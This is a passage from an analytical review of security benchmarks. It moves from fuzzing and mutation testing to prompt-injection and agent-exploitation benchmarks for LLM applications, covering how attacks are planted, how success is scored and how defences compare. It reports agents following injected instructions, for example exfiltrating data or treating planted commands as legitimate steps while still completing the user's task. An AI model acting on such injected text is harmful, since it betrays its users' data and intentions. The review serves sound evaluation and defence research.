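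The organic bugs were also an unusual sample. Other researchers had found the ones in file and SQLite with their own fuzzers, so fuzzing can find them. Years of continuous fuzzing had probably removed most of the easy bugs from file. A new, untested program may still have many organic bugs close to its main path.

The location explanation also has gaps. For the organic bugs in `file`, the fuzzers had covered all but 13 of the 1,831 relevant blocks and still failed, so the difficulty may have been the conditions guarding the last few blocks. Separating the two explanations would require moving the same bug to different distances while keeping its trigger fixed, and no experiment in the study did this.

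Bundt and colleagues conclude that researchers should improve planted bugs rather than abandon them, and still value them as a way to compare fuzzers with few resources. In their tests, QSYM, which can compute inputs that satisfy conditions in the code, found the most bugs in 10 of the 16 competition programs. But no fuzzer found any of the organic bugs, so the study cannot show whether the best fuzzer on planted bugs is also the best on organic ones.

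### Evidence from mutation testing

The best argument for using artificial bugs comes from mutation testing, which developers use to judge how good a set of tests is. A tool makes one small change to a program, such as replacing "less than" with "greater than or equal to" or deleting a statement. The altered program is called a mutant, and a test detects it if the mutant's output differs from the original program's. The method relies on the idea that tests good enough to catch many simple faults will also catch complex ones.

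Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005), in *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?*, tested whether mutants can stand in for real faults, using eight C programs. One of them, a European Space Agency program called Space, had about 5,900 lines and 38 real faults that developers had corrected during testing and use. The other seven had between 137 and 513 lines each and contained faults that ten people had planted by hand, trying to make them as realistic as possible. Andrews and colleagues generated mutants of all eight programs, drew 5,000 random sets of 100 tests for each program, and compared the share of mutants each set detected with the share of faults it detected.

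The mutants resembled the real faults, but the hand-planted faults appeared harder to detect than real ones. This is the opposite of what Bundt and colleagues found for LAVA, so planting does not always make a benchmark too easy. The evidence is narrow, however, because only Space had real faults. No program had both real and hand-planted faults, so comparing the two kinds also means comparing programs of very different sizes. Andrews and colleagues also discarded every mutant that no available test could detect, assuming it behaved exactly like the original program. This may have removed some of the hardest mutants.

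A match in average detection rates also doesn't show that mutants can be used to choose between two sets of tests. For that, the set that catches more mutants must also catch more real faults, and the averages can match even if it doesn't. Correlations can mislead as well, because larger sets of tests catch more faults of every kind. In a study that mixes small and large sets, the two detection rates would rise together even if mutant detection didn't indicate which of two equally large sets is better. Andrews and colleagues avoided this problem by fixing the number of tests at 100.

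Görz, Mathis and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Assessment of Fuzzers using Mutation Analysis*, write that several studies have confirmed the correlation between detecting mutants and detecting real faults, but they don't say how strong it is. Without knowing its strength or whether each study controlled for the number of tests, we can't rely much on the correlation to predict how a tool will do on organic bugs.

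Their experiment shows how much the choice of artificial bug can change a score. They tested four fuzzers on 141,278 mutations in seven programs. The best, AFL++, ran the mutated code in 30.9% of cases and detected only 8.8% of all mutants. AFL++ was also among the eight fuzzers that together found 85% of the planted bugs in the competition programs. The two detection rates come from different programs and counting rules, but the contrast fits where the bugs are placed. Mutations can be anywhere in the code, including places a fuzzer never reaches, while LAVA's bugs are mostly near places a fuzzer reaches quickly.

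The other reason for the low score is that many mutants change what a program does without making it crash. A fuzzer that detects only crashes can trigger such a mutant and record nothing. Some other mutants behave exactly like the original program, so no tool could detect them. Görz and colleagues cite earlier studies that put the share of these equivalent mutants at 10% to 23%.

They also compared their mutations with 100 recently published vulnerabilities and matched 71 to a mutation. The matches are based on the form of the code, so they suggest that simple changes can represent many real flaws, but they don't show that the mutations are as easy to find as the real flaws. Small code changes may be a poor stand-in for the other 29.

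### Synthetic suites and real code

Static analysers, which look for flaws in code without running it, are often tested on the Juliet Test Suite, a collection of more than 80,000 small artificial test cases. Kashyap and colleagues argue that such suites are of limited use for showing how a tool performs on real code. They also think LAVA's bugs are a poor fit for static analysers. LAVA's rare triggers are meant to challenge fuzzers, whereas some famous real bugs, such as Heartbleed, run on most possible inputs.

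In *OpenAnt*, Korda and Evron (2026) describe a more basic problem with Juliet. Its file names reveal the flaw, so a tool that uses a language model can read "SQL injection" in the name and answer correctly without analysing the code. Juliet is also public, so the model may have seen it in training. Citing earlier work, they report that LLM-based detectors were on average 10.5% more accurate on synthetic sets such as Juliet than on real-world ones.

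That figure should not be applied to conventional static analysers, which don't learn from training data in this way, although their developers can still tune them to a well-known benchmark. Even for LLM-based detectors, the gap may have several causes. Korda and Evron also cite a study in which 20% to 71% of the labels in commonly used vulnerability datasets were wrong. A detector that correctly classifies a mislabelled real example is marked wrong, so label errors in the real-world sets could account for some of the difference.

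Kashyap and colleagues built Bug-Injector to plant known bugs in a more realistic setting. It runs a real program on test inputs and records the values of its variables at each statement. It then searches the record for a place where a bug template would fit. For example, one template copies data to a null address, which points nowhere. Bug-Injector found a place in the text-search program grep where a suitable variable was null and inserted the copy operation there, using grep's own variables. Each bug comes with an input that executes it. The surrounding code is real, but whoever supplies the templates still chooses the mix of bugs.

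Kashyap and colleagues use recorded runs to place bugs, partly because other analysers would share the blind spots of any static analysis used instead. If the planting tool cannot follow data through a complicated function, it will put no bugs there, and an analyser with the same weakness will not be penalised. They therefore want benchmark builders to use different techniques from the tools being tested. They found that two leading open-source analysers, Clang Static Analyzer and Infer, both missed planted bugs that seemed to be within their scope. Such misses reveal specific weaknesses, even if the mix of planted bugs does not match the mix in real software.

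### What applies to LLM-based applications

The programs in these experiments did not contain language models, but Mills's arithmetic applies to any detector. Agent Audit found about 95% of the annotated vulnerabilities in its benchmark. If a company scanned its own applications with it and confirmed 100 real flaws, the formula would give a total of about 105. If organic flaws were half as likely to be found as the annotated ones, the total would be about 210. The company could not tell from the benchmark score alone which total was right.

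The lessons about location and telltale traces apply best to ordinary flaws in an application's code, such as a file tool that can read outside its permitted folder. A scanner looks for these flaws in much the same way whether or not a language model calls the tool. The attacker's input may be only a few lines from the dangerous operation in a short benchmark sample, but may pass through a dozen functions in several files in a deployed application. Benchmark makers could report the number of steps between input and operation for both planted and organic flaws, as Bundt and colleagues did for fuzzers.

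The finding that planted bugs are easier applies to prompt injection only by analogy. Fuzzers had trouble because they had to reach distant code and satisfy exact conditions. An attacker who writes to the mail assistant has to get a model to follow an instruction, and the difficulty of that can't be measured by distance from a main path or by the presence of a magic value. The planted scenario may be easier than a real one because the send tool doesn't require confirmation. It may also be harder, because the benchmark's maker wrote a single clumsy message where a real attacker would have tried fifty. Without a comparison on deployed assistants, we don't know whether the benchmark makes attacks look easier or harder than they are.

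How a benchmark detects success can create a shortcut here too. The mail scenario uses a random string as its decoy, so a filter that blocks outgoing messages containing random-looking strings would stop every leak the verifier can detect. But it would let through real account notes written in plain English.

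## How does the way a benchmark is built limit what it shows?

A flaw in a real application can become a benchmark case only if someone notices it, discloses it and rebuilds it in a form that a program can check. Each step removes some kinds of flaw more than others, so the mix of flaws in reproduced cases differs from the mix in deployed software. Benchmark makers who write or generate their own cases skip most of these steps, but their mix depends on which flaws they thought of and could automate.

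### From a real flaw to a test case

A collection of known flaws cannot show how common a flaw is, because it leaves out sound applications. Suppose one company's developers unintentionally let a staff mail assistant send mail to any address, while other companies build similar assistants and restrict the send tool properly. The collection could include the first assistant but not the others, and a prevalence estimate has to count them all.

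Somebody then has to notice the flaw. Researchers search some software much harder than others, such as projects that pay bounties for flaws. Some flaws are also harder to recognise. An assistant that follows instructions in a stranger's email once in fifty attempts will probably pass a quick test. Unnoticed flaws leave no record, so nobody can say how many are missed at this stage.

The company may also fix the flaw without telling the public. He, Patel and Wang (2026) acknowledge in *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* that their collection of 24 published flaws in MCP software misses any fixed this way. Of the 24, 21 are rated high or critical in severity. He et al. suggest this is because MCP servers often have privileged access to files and databases, which makes mistakes more damaging. But people may also be less likely to report minor flaws, and we can't tell the two explanations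 apart from the 24 published cases alone.

Researchers normally need the code to rebuild a disclosed flaw. The 12 projects in Liang and colleagues' benchmark, AgentXploit-Bench, are all open source, and so are the 230 components whose records Ma and colleagues searched. Some of these, such as LangChain and LlamaIndex, are frameworks that developers use to build applications. A company's mistakes in its own deployment, such as giving a chatbot's database account too many permissions, usually don't appear in any public repository.

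The flawed version must also still run. AgentXploit-Bench excludes any case that needs proprietary infrastructure, which would rule out an assistant that works only with a company's internal systems. In an early version of their paper, Ma and colleagues identified 205 flaws involving a language model but built working tests for only 101, because the others lacked an identifiable software version, an adequate description or enough detail to reproduce them reliably. The 116 runnable cases described earlier come from the latest version of the paper and are not comparable with these counts, because the early definition also included flaws whose only effect was on the model itself.

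Finally, a program must be able to check whether the attack succeeded. If the stranger's email made the assistant leave an urgent invoice out of its summary, no file would change and no message would go out, so the program would have little to check. *VAST* (Wan, 2026), a system that generates vulnerable web services, scores each type of flaw by how well a program on the server can verify it and excludes types that score below 0.50. Client-side cross-site scripting, in which the attacker's code runs in the victim's browser, scores 0.25 and is therefore excluded.

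The equivalent in an LLM-based application is a chat window that displays the model's HTML unfiltered. Ma and colleagues' LiLCVE dataset includes four cases of unsafe display. Of 20 combinations of automated repair tool and language model, 15 repaired none of them. Four cases are too few for a reliable rate, but they don't support the idea that hard-to-check flaws are trivial.

### What the count of discarded records means

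He and colleagues started from the CVE database, a public register that numbers each disclosed vulnerability. They searched it for records from January 2025 to February 2026 that matched "MCP" or "Model Context Protocol".

| Step | Records removed | Records left |
|---|---|---|
| Search results | | 119 |
| Remove duplicates and reserved or rejected entries | 11 | 108 |
| Remove records in which "MCP" means something else | 72 | 36 |
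| Remove records with no specific MCP component | 8 | 28 |
| Remove incomplete or unconfirmed records | 4 | 24 |

Of the 95 discarded records, 72 came up because MCP is also an abbreviation in chip packaging, industrial control and healthcare. The share of records discarded, about four-fifths, therefore doesn't measure the share of flaws lost. The step most likely to have removed real MCP flaws discarded only four records. Any flaws that nobody noticed or disclosed were missing before the search began, so the table can't show how many there were. The 24 remaining records are not yet working test cases, and some would probably be lost in turning them into scenarios.

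The surviving cases are mostly conventional software flaws. Command injection, remote code execution and path traversal (reaching files outside a permitted folder) make up 16 of the 24, and 18 involve missing checks on input. None is listed as prompt injection, which He and colleagues treat as distinct from the software flaws they study. A case can still involve both. In Anthropic's MCP server for Git, a version-control system, an attacker who used prompt injection to influence the tool's arguments could run commands on the host, but the recorded flaw is in how the server handled those arguments. A scanner could therefore score well on a benchmark built from these records by finding unchecked input, even if it couldn't detect that a stranger's email can influence what the mail assistant does.

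### Planted cases and their answer key

OpenA2A's *damn-vulnerable-ai-agent* is a collection of deliberately insecure AI agents for security training and for testing security tools. OpenA2A also makes HackMyAgent, a scanner for such agents. According to the project's README, the collection has about 85 scenarios, each with a folder of vulnerable files and an answer key. The key lists the HackMyAgent checks "confirmed to fire" on those files.

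This makes the set a good regression test for HackMyAgent, but it can't measure the scanner's recall, because the key omits any flaw the scanner doesn't detect. For a rival scanner, the score would measure agreement with HackMyAgent. If the rival found a real flaw that HackMyAgent misses, a strict comparison with the key would count it as a false alarm. Kashyap and colleagues wanted benchmark builders to avoid this kind of shared blind spot.

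The README also reports how often seven attack texts succeed against some of the agents. The rate is 0% for SecureBot and 86% for LegacyBot. OpenA2A designed SecureBot as the hardened example and gave LegacyBot every vulnerability in the collection, so these rates mainly confirm that the agents work as designed. The README adds that real agents encounter the same attacks on the web, but even if they do, we still would not know how many of them resemble LegacyBot.

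### Reproduced cases and the weight of one project

Liang and colleagues took their candidates from public disclosures between 2023 and 2025. They kept a case only if it met three conditions:

- The flaw permits a concrete harm, such as command execution, unauthorised file access or data theft.
- The vulnerable version and everything it depends on can run without proprietary infrastructure.
- An external verifier can check the outcome deterministically.

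A language model helped narrow down the candidates, and the researchers then manually checked every case they kept. The manual check catches cases that should not have been included, but it misses suitable ones that the model discarded. The MCP study addressed this risk better because two researchers reviewed a sample of 30 excluded records.

The resulting 72 cases are spread unevenly over the 12 projects. GPT_Academic, an assistant for academic reading and writing, supplies 22 of them, while OpenHands and RAGFlow supply one each. A project's share depends on how many of its flaws people disclosed and the researchers could rebuild, which may have little to do with how many people use it. In the first of three runs, the results differed sharply between GPT_Academic and the rest:

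| System | GPT_Academic (22 cases) | Other 11 projects (50 cases) | All 72 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentXploit | 19 (86%) | 24 (48%) | 43 (60%) |
| Codex | 14 (64%) | 14 (28%) | 28 (39%) |

Without GPT_Academic, both success rates fall by more than 10 percentage points, but AgentXploit's lead only shrinks from 21 points to 20. The comparison between the two systems is much less sensitive to the choice of projects than either success rate is. Readers should not expect AgentXploit to reach 60% on a new project, and even the 48% rate without GPT_Academic is an average over 11 projects with between 1 and 10 cases each. If all cases within a project had the same result, the 72 cases would provide only as much information as about six independent ones.

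Public disclosure causes another problem, because a language model may have seen the flaw or its fix in training. Liang and colleagues tested for this on 20 cases by renaming functions and variables, deleting comments and moving files. The share of attack paths their system identified fell only from 71.7% to 68.3%. This suggests the system did not depend much on familiar names, although it could still have benefited from remembering how a type of flaw works.

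### Generated cases and cosmetic variants

VAST generates its cases automatically. Its targets are ordinary web services that an LLM agent attacks, so its scores don't measure the security of LLM-based applications. VAST is still useful here because Wan documents the construction in unusual detail, including what went wrong.

Every generated case had to pass four automatic checks, which Wan calls gates. A normal user's request must work without leaking anything, a prepared exploit must succeed, incomplete attacks must fail, and switching on a patch must stop the exploit without breaking the normal request. All 1,597 cases passed. The cases are grouped into topics, each of which is one flaw together with its software and business setting. Wan then read the code of 12 topics line by line, and seven had to be removed. One was supposed to involve Kerberos, a network login system, but only looked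 up a ticket. Another was supposed to give the attacker control of a shell, but returned a proof of success when the request matched expected text.

Such an imitation can pass because the gates test only inputs and outputs. A text match gives the right answer to both the exploit and a harmless request, and a patch switch can turn it off. The other five of the 12 topics stayed in with narrower descriptions, so none of the 12 was quite what its label claimed. That rate should not be extended to the other 76 topics, because the 12 were added later and had more ambitious labels. But the 76 received only an automated scan for the expected kinds of code and fresh runs of the gates, which can't rule out similar problems.

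After the audit, VAST had 1,387 cases, of which 1,028 are random variants of the other 359. All the cases derive from 109 flaws in 72 families. Eleven of those families share one pattern (steal a signing key, then use it to sign a request), so there are arguably only 62 distinct families. Wan warns that "skin-swapping", or changing the business setting around the same flaw, can make a benchmark look more diverse than it is.

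The same thing can easily happen with the mail assistant. If the benchmark's maker replaces the delivery company's inbox with a dentist's, she has a second scenario but is still testing the same unguarded send tool. The variant helps show whether the result depends on the inbox's contents, but it adds almost nothing to what we know about other flaws.

### Replacing the model with prepared output

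When Ma and colleagues use LiLCVE to test automated repairs, they replay fixed payloads instead of running a live model. In one LlamaIndex flaw, for example, the application asks a language model to write a database query and then runs whatever comes back. An attacker can get the model to write an `ATTACH DATABASE` command, which creates a file on the server. The benchmark supplies this kind of malicious output as if the model had just written it, then checks whether the repaired code still allows the harm.

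Besides being repeatable, such a test separates two explanations for a failed attack. With a live model in the loop, an attack might fail after a repair because the repair works, or because the model happened not to write the command this time. With prepared output, only the code can make the difference. The price becomes clear when the chance of harm in one attempt is split into two factors:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{malicious output}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{malicious output}).$$

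LiLCVE tests only the second factor, whether the code lets malicious output do harm. Its result would be the same whether attackers could get the malicious command from the model in 1% of attempts or 90%. This restriction is sensible for judging a repair, because if the code never lets malicious output do harm, the product is zero for every model, including future ones. But the missing factor may matter most for estimating how often attacks on a deployed application succeed.

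The prepared outputs must also cover enough variants. In ChuanhuChatGPT, a chat interface, a repair tool blocked three variants of an attack that made the model's HTML run in the user's browser. But a message already wrapped in the application's own HTML followed a different code path, and the attack still worked. If the benchmark had contained only those three variants, the repair would have passed.

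### Hints, benign controls and scoring rules

Even with a fixed set of cases, the score depends on what the benchmark's maker tells the attacker. Liang and colleagues and Wan both ran the same cases with different amounts of information:

| Test | Success without the extra information | Success with it | What the attacker learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentXploit-Bench | 59.3% | 88.0% | A description of the flaw and the attack's goal |
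| VAST, 30 cases with three models | 12 of 90 | 76 of 90 | The procedure for getting through the service's workflow |
| VAST, one task-queue service | 0 of 18 | 18 of 18 | A list of the installed modules |

The models did little better when Wan named the kinds of precondition but not the exact fields or their order, succeeding in 14 of 90 runs instead of 12. In the task-queue service, they guessed 67 different module names, all of them wrong. They therefore scored zero on that service because they lacked the name, not because they couldn't exploit the flaw.

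The appropriate version depends on which attacker is being studied. Supplying the entry point is realistic when testing a mail assistant, because anyone can guess that email is a way in, but an auditor facing an unfamiliar repository has to find the entry point. In AgentXploit-Bench, even the attacker without a description can read the source code, and Liang and colleagues say this attacker does not represent a typical outsider.

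Benign controls, which check that normal use still works, can change a score just as much. One repair tool tried to fix the LlamaIndex flaw by blocking dangerous keywords, but the repaired application also rejected harmless queries containing the word "attach". Ma and colleagues count such a repair as a failure. SWE-agent, a program that uses a language model to repair code, made 164 attempts on the 41 flaws that need the model's participation, using four models. It succeeded in 56, or 34%. In another 25 attempts, the repair stopped the attack but broke something else. Without the controls, the success rate would have been 49%.

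Annotation rules determine which findings count as correct. Liang and colleagues checked all five findings that their system reported in the OpenHands repository. Two were real flaws within the benchmark's scope, one was a real flaw outside it, and two were false alarms. Precision is 40% if only real flaws within the scope count, and 60% if all real flaws do. In four projects, the system also found eight real flaws that were not in the answer key, and it received no credit for them. An answer key built from disclosed flaws can't include undisclosed ones, so a finding that isn't in the key may still be real.

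Automatic failure labels need similar care. One of VAST's rules labelled a run as having missed a hidden step if the attacker never reached that part of the workflow. It gave the same label to runs in which the model stopped without sending any requests. This happened in 7 of the 14 failures among the 90 runs with the full guide. Wan counts these 7 separately because they don't show which step was difficult.

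A verifier can credit an attack that failed or miss one that succeeded. VAST's imitation shell would have credited attackers for an exploit that never took place. In AgentXploit-Bench, each verifier checks for one outcome, so an attacker who uses the flaw to cause some other harm gets no credit. The researchers ran a known exploit against every case before admitting it, which shows that the verifier recognises at least one real success, but not that it recognises all of them.

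### What narrow construction makes possible

All these restrictions make it possible to compare two runs that differ in only one respect, whereas two deployed applications almost always differ in several. When only one thing differs, any change in the result must come from that difference or from chance.

Wan used this control to study what makes a flaw hard to exploit. The language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro attacked nine flaws twice, once when they were easy to reach and once behind a workflow that required an extra header, matching records and a draft in two stages. It exploited seven of the nine in the easy version and none behind the workflow. Differences between flaws can't explain the drop, because the flaws were the same both times. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, even with only nine pairs (p = 0.016). A field study might also find fewer successful attacks on applications with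 long workflows, but it could not rule out that those applications also had better developers.

OpenA2A offers a similar comparison. Two of its agents run the same code, but only one has the project's access control, AIM, switched on. Both receive the same injected instruction and try to send data out, but only the unprotected one succeeds. When AIM is switched off, the other agent leaks as well. The README claims only that AIM denied one particular outbound action, not that AIM secures the agent, and it notes that data can still leak through the chat.

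Known answers also let evaluators see at which stage a tool fails. In the first run on AgentXploit-Bench, AgentXploit failed on 29 cases. In 20 it never identified the attack path, and in 9 it identified the path but could not exploit it. Nobody could make this breakdown on a deployed application, where a flaw the tool misses normally stays unknown.

The benchmark's maker still decides which causes to vary and how strongly. Wan added the workflow to the nine flaws and does not claim that such flaws naturally occur behind workflows. The drop from seven successes to none shows that extra steps can stop this model. Their protection in practice depends on how many real applications have such steps and whether an attacker can find the procedure in the documentation.

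## How much does a result depend on the model, the attack and the date?

When an attack depends on how the model responds, its success rate can change severalfold if researchers swap the model, the program around it or the attacker. Changing the model makes little or no difference if the flaw is in ordinary code, such as a tool that anyone can call without logging in.

### What a success rate is conditional on

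Alpay and Alpay write the output of an LLM-based application as

$$Y = M(D(s, u, o, \pi);\ \rho).$$

Here $s$ is the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), $u$ is the user's request, $o$ is the untrusted text, and $\pi$ is the application's policy on what it may do. The defence $D$ can filter or relabel text before the model $M$ reads it, and $\rho$ stands for the random draws the model makes as it writes. Running the same scenario again changes only $\rho$. The attack success rate is therefore a probability with everything else held fixed:

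$$\text{ASR} = P(\text{success} \mid M, D, s, u, \pi, \text{tools}, \text{attacker}, k),$$

where $k$ is the number of attempts the attacker gets.

The mail assistant's 30% rate holds for one version of the model, one set of instructions and tools, and one message from the stranger. The rate may rise or fall if the provider updates the model, the company connects a calendar, or the stranger rewrites the message. The new rate can't be worked out from the old one, so the scenario has to be run again.

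### Ten attempts at 5%

The number of attempts is an exception, because its effect follows from a simple formula if the attempts are independent. When each one succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $k$ succeeds is

$$1 - (1-p)^k.$$

If each email from a stranger independently has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is $1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40$. Two papers could therefore report 5% and 40% for the same assistant, depending on whether they measure success over one email or ten.

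A benchmark's 5% attack success rate is usually an average over scenarios that differ in vulnerability. If every scenario had the same 5% chance of breaking per attempt, ten independent attempts would break about 40% of them. Differences between scenarios can only lower that figure. If half the scenarios have a 10% chance per attempt and the other half are immune, ten attempts break about 33% of all scenarios. If attacks always succeed in one scenario in twenty and never in the rest, ten attempts break 5%, the same as one attempt.

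An attacker who learns from each failure can do better than that. An attacker who resends the same email to an assistant running at temperature zero should get the same result each time, and so gains nothing.

### Three attackers on AgentDojo

AgentDojo, released in 2024, gives an agent simulated tools for everyday work and divides its tasks into four suites: banking, Slack (a workplace chat service), travel and general office work. Pairing user tasks with attacker tasks gives 629 combinations. The benchmark fixes where the attacker's text appears, and the agent can take several steps. AgentDojo then checks the state of the simulated environment to see whether the attack succeeded, and scores the user's task separately.

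Liang and colleagues used AgentDojo to compare the attacking half of their auditing system, the Exploiter Agent, with AgentDojo's hand-written attack templates and an automated method called AgentVigil:

| Attack method | Banking | Slack | Travel | Office work | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written templates | 32.6% | 92.4% | 30.7% | 30.8% | 41.5% |
| AgentVigil | 60.4% | 90.5% | 23.3% | 47.9% | 52.7% |
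| Exploiter Agent | 75.0% | 100.0% | 75.4% | 74.2% | 79.2% |

All three methods attacked the same target, an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. It is less clear whether they had the same budget. Liang and colleagues ran them in the same environment and protocol, but the stated limit of 50 rounds of revision applies to their own system and its variants. Before any revision, the Exploiter Agent succeeded in 48.0% of cases, only 6.5 points more than the hand-written templates. The other 31 points of its lead came from revising and trying again. Its final rate fell to 69.1% when it learned only whether each attempt had worked, and not how the target had responded.

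These results also show that the formula for independent attempts can overestimate how many cases will fail. If every case had a 48% chance of failing on each attempt, 96% would fail within five attempts. But about a fifth of the cases had still not failed after 50 rounds, even though the attacker revised its text each time. GPT-4.1 evidently resists some combinations much better than others.

The ranking of the methods also depends on the mix of tasks. AgentVigil is 11 points ahead of the hand-written templates overall but behind them on Slack and travel tasks, so a benchmark of mostly travel tasks would have reversed their order.

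### Template attacks and self-contained tasks

*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* compares five common benchmarks, including AgentDojo, and criticises them all for relying on template attacks, which use prewritten text that isn't tailored to the task. Of the 37 attack papers in the survey, 14 use automated search to find effective wording. A defence that stops the templates may therefore be untested against the kind of attack that researchers now study.

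Liang and colleagues' comparison supports this criticism. With the same tasks and model, AgentDojo's attack templates succeeded about half as often as the strongest attacker. But the weakness is in the supplied attacks, not the tasks, since anyone can run a stronger attacker on the same tasks, as Liang and colleagues did.

The survey's other criticism is that, in the five benchmarks' tasks, the agent usually needs little information beyond the user's request to decide what to do. "Summarise this morning's mail" is a request of this kind. "Pay the invoice if the supplier has confirmed delivery" instead requires the agent to read the supplier's email before deciding whether to pay. A defence that prevents emails from influencing the agent's actions would do well on the first request but make the second impossible. The survey found that 34 of 41 published defences cannot handle requests of the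 second kind without human help, a limitation that the common benchmarks barely measure.

To measure this effect, the survey introduces a benchmark called AgentPI, in which the agent has to rely on what it reads. Progent, a defence that restricts which tools an agent may use and how, stopped almost all attacks that tried to make the agent call a different tool, but it also reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed to below 30%. When the injected text instead corrupted a fact that the agent legitimately needed, neither Progent nor the other strong defences did much better than no defence. These tests all used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. They show that a defence that does well on one set of tasks can do badly on another, but the rates may be quite different for newer models.

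### Nineteen models on one benchmark

Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *INFUSE*, varied the model much more widely. They tested 19 models in 26,220 attacked runs without defences. Their agent works through a command line on 40 tasks, such as fixing bugs, organising files and setting up software. They wrote 56 adversarial instructions and planted them in file names, file contents, configuration files, terminal output or archives, depending on which of these a task offered. The tasks require the agent to read its surroundings, which partly answers the survey's second criticism. The first still applies, since the 56 instructions are fixed texts and 50 of them are added to the end of existing material.

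According to a language model that judged the recorded runs, attacks succeeded in 19.6% of runs for the average model. Rates for individual models ranged from 3.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 41.9% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The 3.2% figure is misleading because a spending limit cut many of Claude Sonnet 4.6's runs short, and Nguyen and colleagues warn against reading it as robustness. Without that model, the lowest rate is 8.4%, about a fifth of the highest. Some of the remaining difference may come from uneven coverage, since one model has only 94 runs and another has 1,977.

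The choice of task mattered at least as much. Averaged over models, the rate was 4.6% on an image-processing task and 51.6% on a technical-writing task. Part of this gap may come from differences in where an instruction can be hidden, but the tasks also differ in length and kind of work, and these causes can't be separated using whole-task averages.

Newer models were not consistently safer, as four OpenAI models show:

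| Model | Attacks successful, according to the judge | Attacks successful, according to automatic checks | User's task completed when there was no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16.8% | 7.5% | 17.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 33.8% | 27.1% | 77.5% |
| GPT-5 | 26.3% | 25.8% | 92.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.6% | 19.6% | 92.5% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model, has a lower attack success rate than either of its next two successors. It may simply be less skilled, since a model that seldom completes the user's task may also fail at the attacker's. GPT-5, a capable agent, often treated the injected instruction as a legitimate step in the job. It finished the user's task in 94.3% of attacked runs, so a user who checked only the finished work would usually have seen nothing wrong.

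### Two verdicts on the same run

The judge and the automatic checks also rank the models differently. The judge rates GPT-5.4 as safer than GPT-3.5 Turbo, but attacks succeed more than twice as often on GPT-5.4 when measured by the automatic checks, which look for traces such as a changed file or a request to the attacker's address.

The two measures gave different results in 10.8% of the 40,625 runs in Nguyen and colleagues' breakdown, which includes runs with defences. The rate is this low because neither measure recorded a success in most runs. At least one measure recorded a success in 9,595 runs, and both did in only 5,206 of those, or 54%.

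Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of the disagreements. When only the judge recorded a success, the agent had typically begun to follow the instruction without completing it. When only the automatic checks recorded one, the agent had usually done something ordinary that happened to match the checks' pattern. The first kind of disagreement depends partly on how success is defined. A researcher studying whether models can be misled may want to count partial compliance, while a company worried about stolen data may not.

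The judge, GPT-4o mini, is also one of the 19 models tested, and it makes mistakes. When it judged 388 recordings a second time, it gave the same verdict on about 90% of them. In a separate sample of runs labelled by three people, it missed 24 of the 60 (40%) in which they found that the agent had complied. That figure probably overstates how often it misses compliance, because the sample deliberately included many runs on which judges had disagreed. A majority vote of three models from different companies agreed with the human labels much better.

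### The same model in a different program

A model's harness is the program that gives it instructions and tools and runs its commands. INFUSE uses a simple one called Mini-SWE-Agent. To test the harness's effect, Nguyen and colleagues took 456 cases in which an attack had succeeded and replayed them in two commercial coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI, without changing the model, task or attack. The attack succeeded again in 102 cases, or 22%.

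The harness probably doesn't explain the whole drop. Nguyen and colleagues chose cases that had succeeded once, and some of those would have failed on a second try even in the original harness. Some agents also performed poorly in the new harnesses. GPT-4o mini completed the user's task in 20.5% of its replays in Claude Code and 13.6% in Codex CLI, compared with 62.6% of its attacked runs on the full benchmark. An agent that gets stuck early may never act on the injected instruction. The replays also cannot show whether the commercial harnesses are safer overall, because they leave out attacks that failed in Mini-SWE-Agent but might have worked elsewhere.

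How well a defence works also depends on the harness. Progent nearly eliminated one class of attack on GPT-4o mini in AgentPI. When Nguyen and colleagues adapted it to command-line agents, the attack success rate for the same model went from 46.5% to 43.0%, a change that chance could explain. They limit their conclusion to this adaptation because Progent was designed for agents with separate, clearly defined tools. A company that installs its own version of a published defence still has to test that version.

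Selecting difficult cases can also change the rate considerably. Nguyen and colleagues compared defences using 20 attacks and up to ten tasks on which agents were especially vulnerable. Five undefended models averaged 58.2% on this subset and about 25% on the full benchmark. Repeatedly telling the model to follow only the user's original instruction lowered the subset average to 14.3%. The full-benchmark average is too low to fall by the same 44 points.

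### What three small models can show

Shayoni and colleagues ran 80 attack scenarios from their network-operations benchmark on each of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, which makes them small by current standards. The share of unsafe actions depended heavily on the combination of model and defence:

| Defence | Qwen2.5 | Llama 3.1 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3% | 58.8% | 92.5% |
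| Safety instructions in the prompt | 63.8% | 3.8% | 9.0% |
| Markers around untrusted text (spotlighting) | 48.8% | 1.3% | 5.0% |
| A second call to the model to review the action | 28.8% | 0.0% | 1.3% |
| Policy gate that checks approval records | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Mistral was almost as vulnerable as Qwen2.5 without a defence, but with spotlighting its attack success rate was about a tenth of Qwen2.5's. Testing a model without a defence therefore doesn't show how well it will respond to a warning. The average rate with spotlighting across the three models, 18.3%, isn't representative of any of them.

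The wording of the attack also mattered. Half the scenarios contain blunt malicious instructions, and half contain plausible claims of authority, such as a false approval. With spotlighting, the unsafe share was 8.3% for blunt instructions and 28.3% for plausible claims.

The benchmark is a limited guide to real network operations. The tickets, logs and chat messages are synthetic, and the six tools are mock-ups. Each run ends after the model proposes one action, so an agent can't investigate first and an attacker can't mislead it gradually. Shayoni and colleagues repaired formatting errors before scoring. Across all 130 scenarios, 77% of the undefended agents' outputs needed such repairs, often because they used a non-standard name for a device or an argument. Real network software might have rejected some of those commands. The unsafe share therefore measures which action the model chose,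 not how often a network would have changed.

All three models ran once per scenario at temperature zero, so a slight preference for the unsafe action looks the same in the table as a strong one.

### Results with a date

A benchmark's scenarios can stay the same for years, but the models behind a commercial service change. Nguyen and colleagues identify only two of their 12 commercial models by a dated version. They reached most of the others through names that point to the latest release, so anyone who repeats the experiment with the same names may test different models. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku before the researchers could run it without attacks, so they have no baseline for it. Open models avoid this problem because anyone can keep a copy. INFUSE records the exact revision of its seven open models, and Shayoni and colleagues ran all three of theirs locally.

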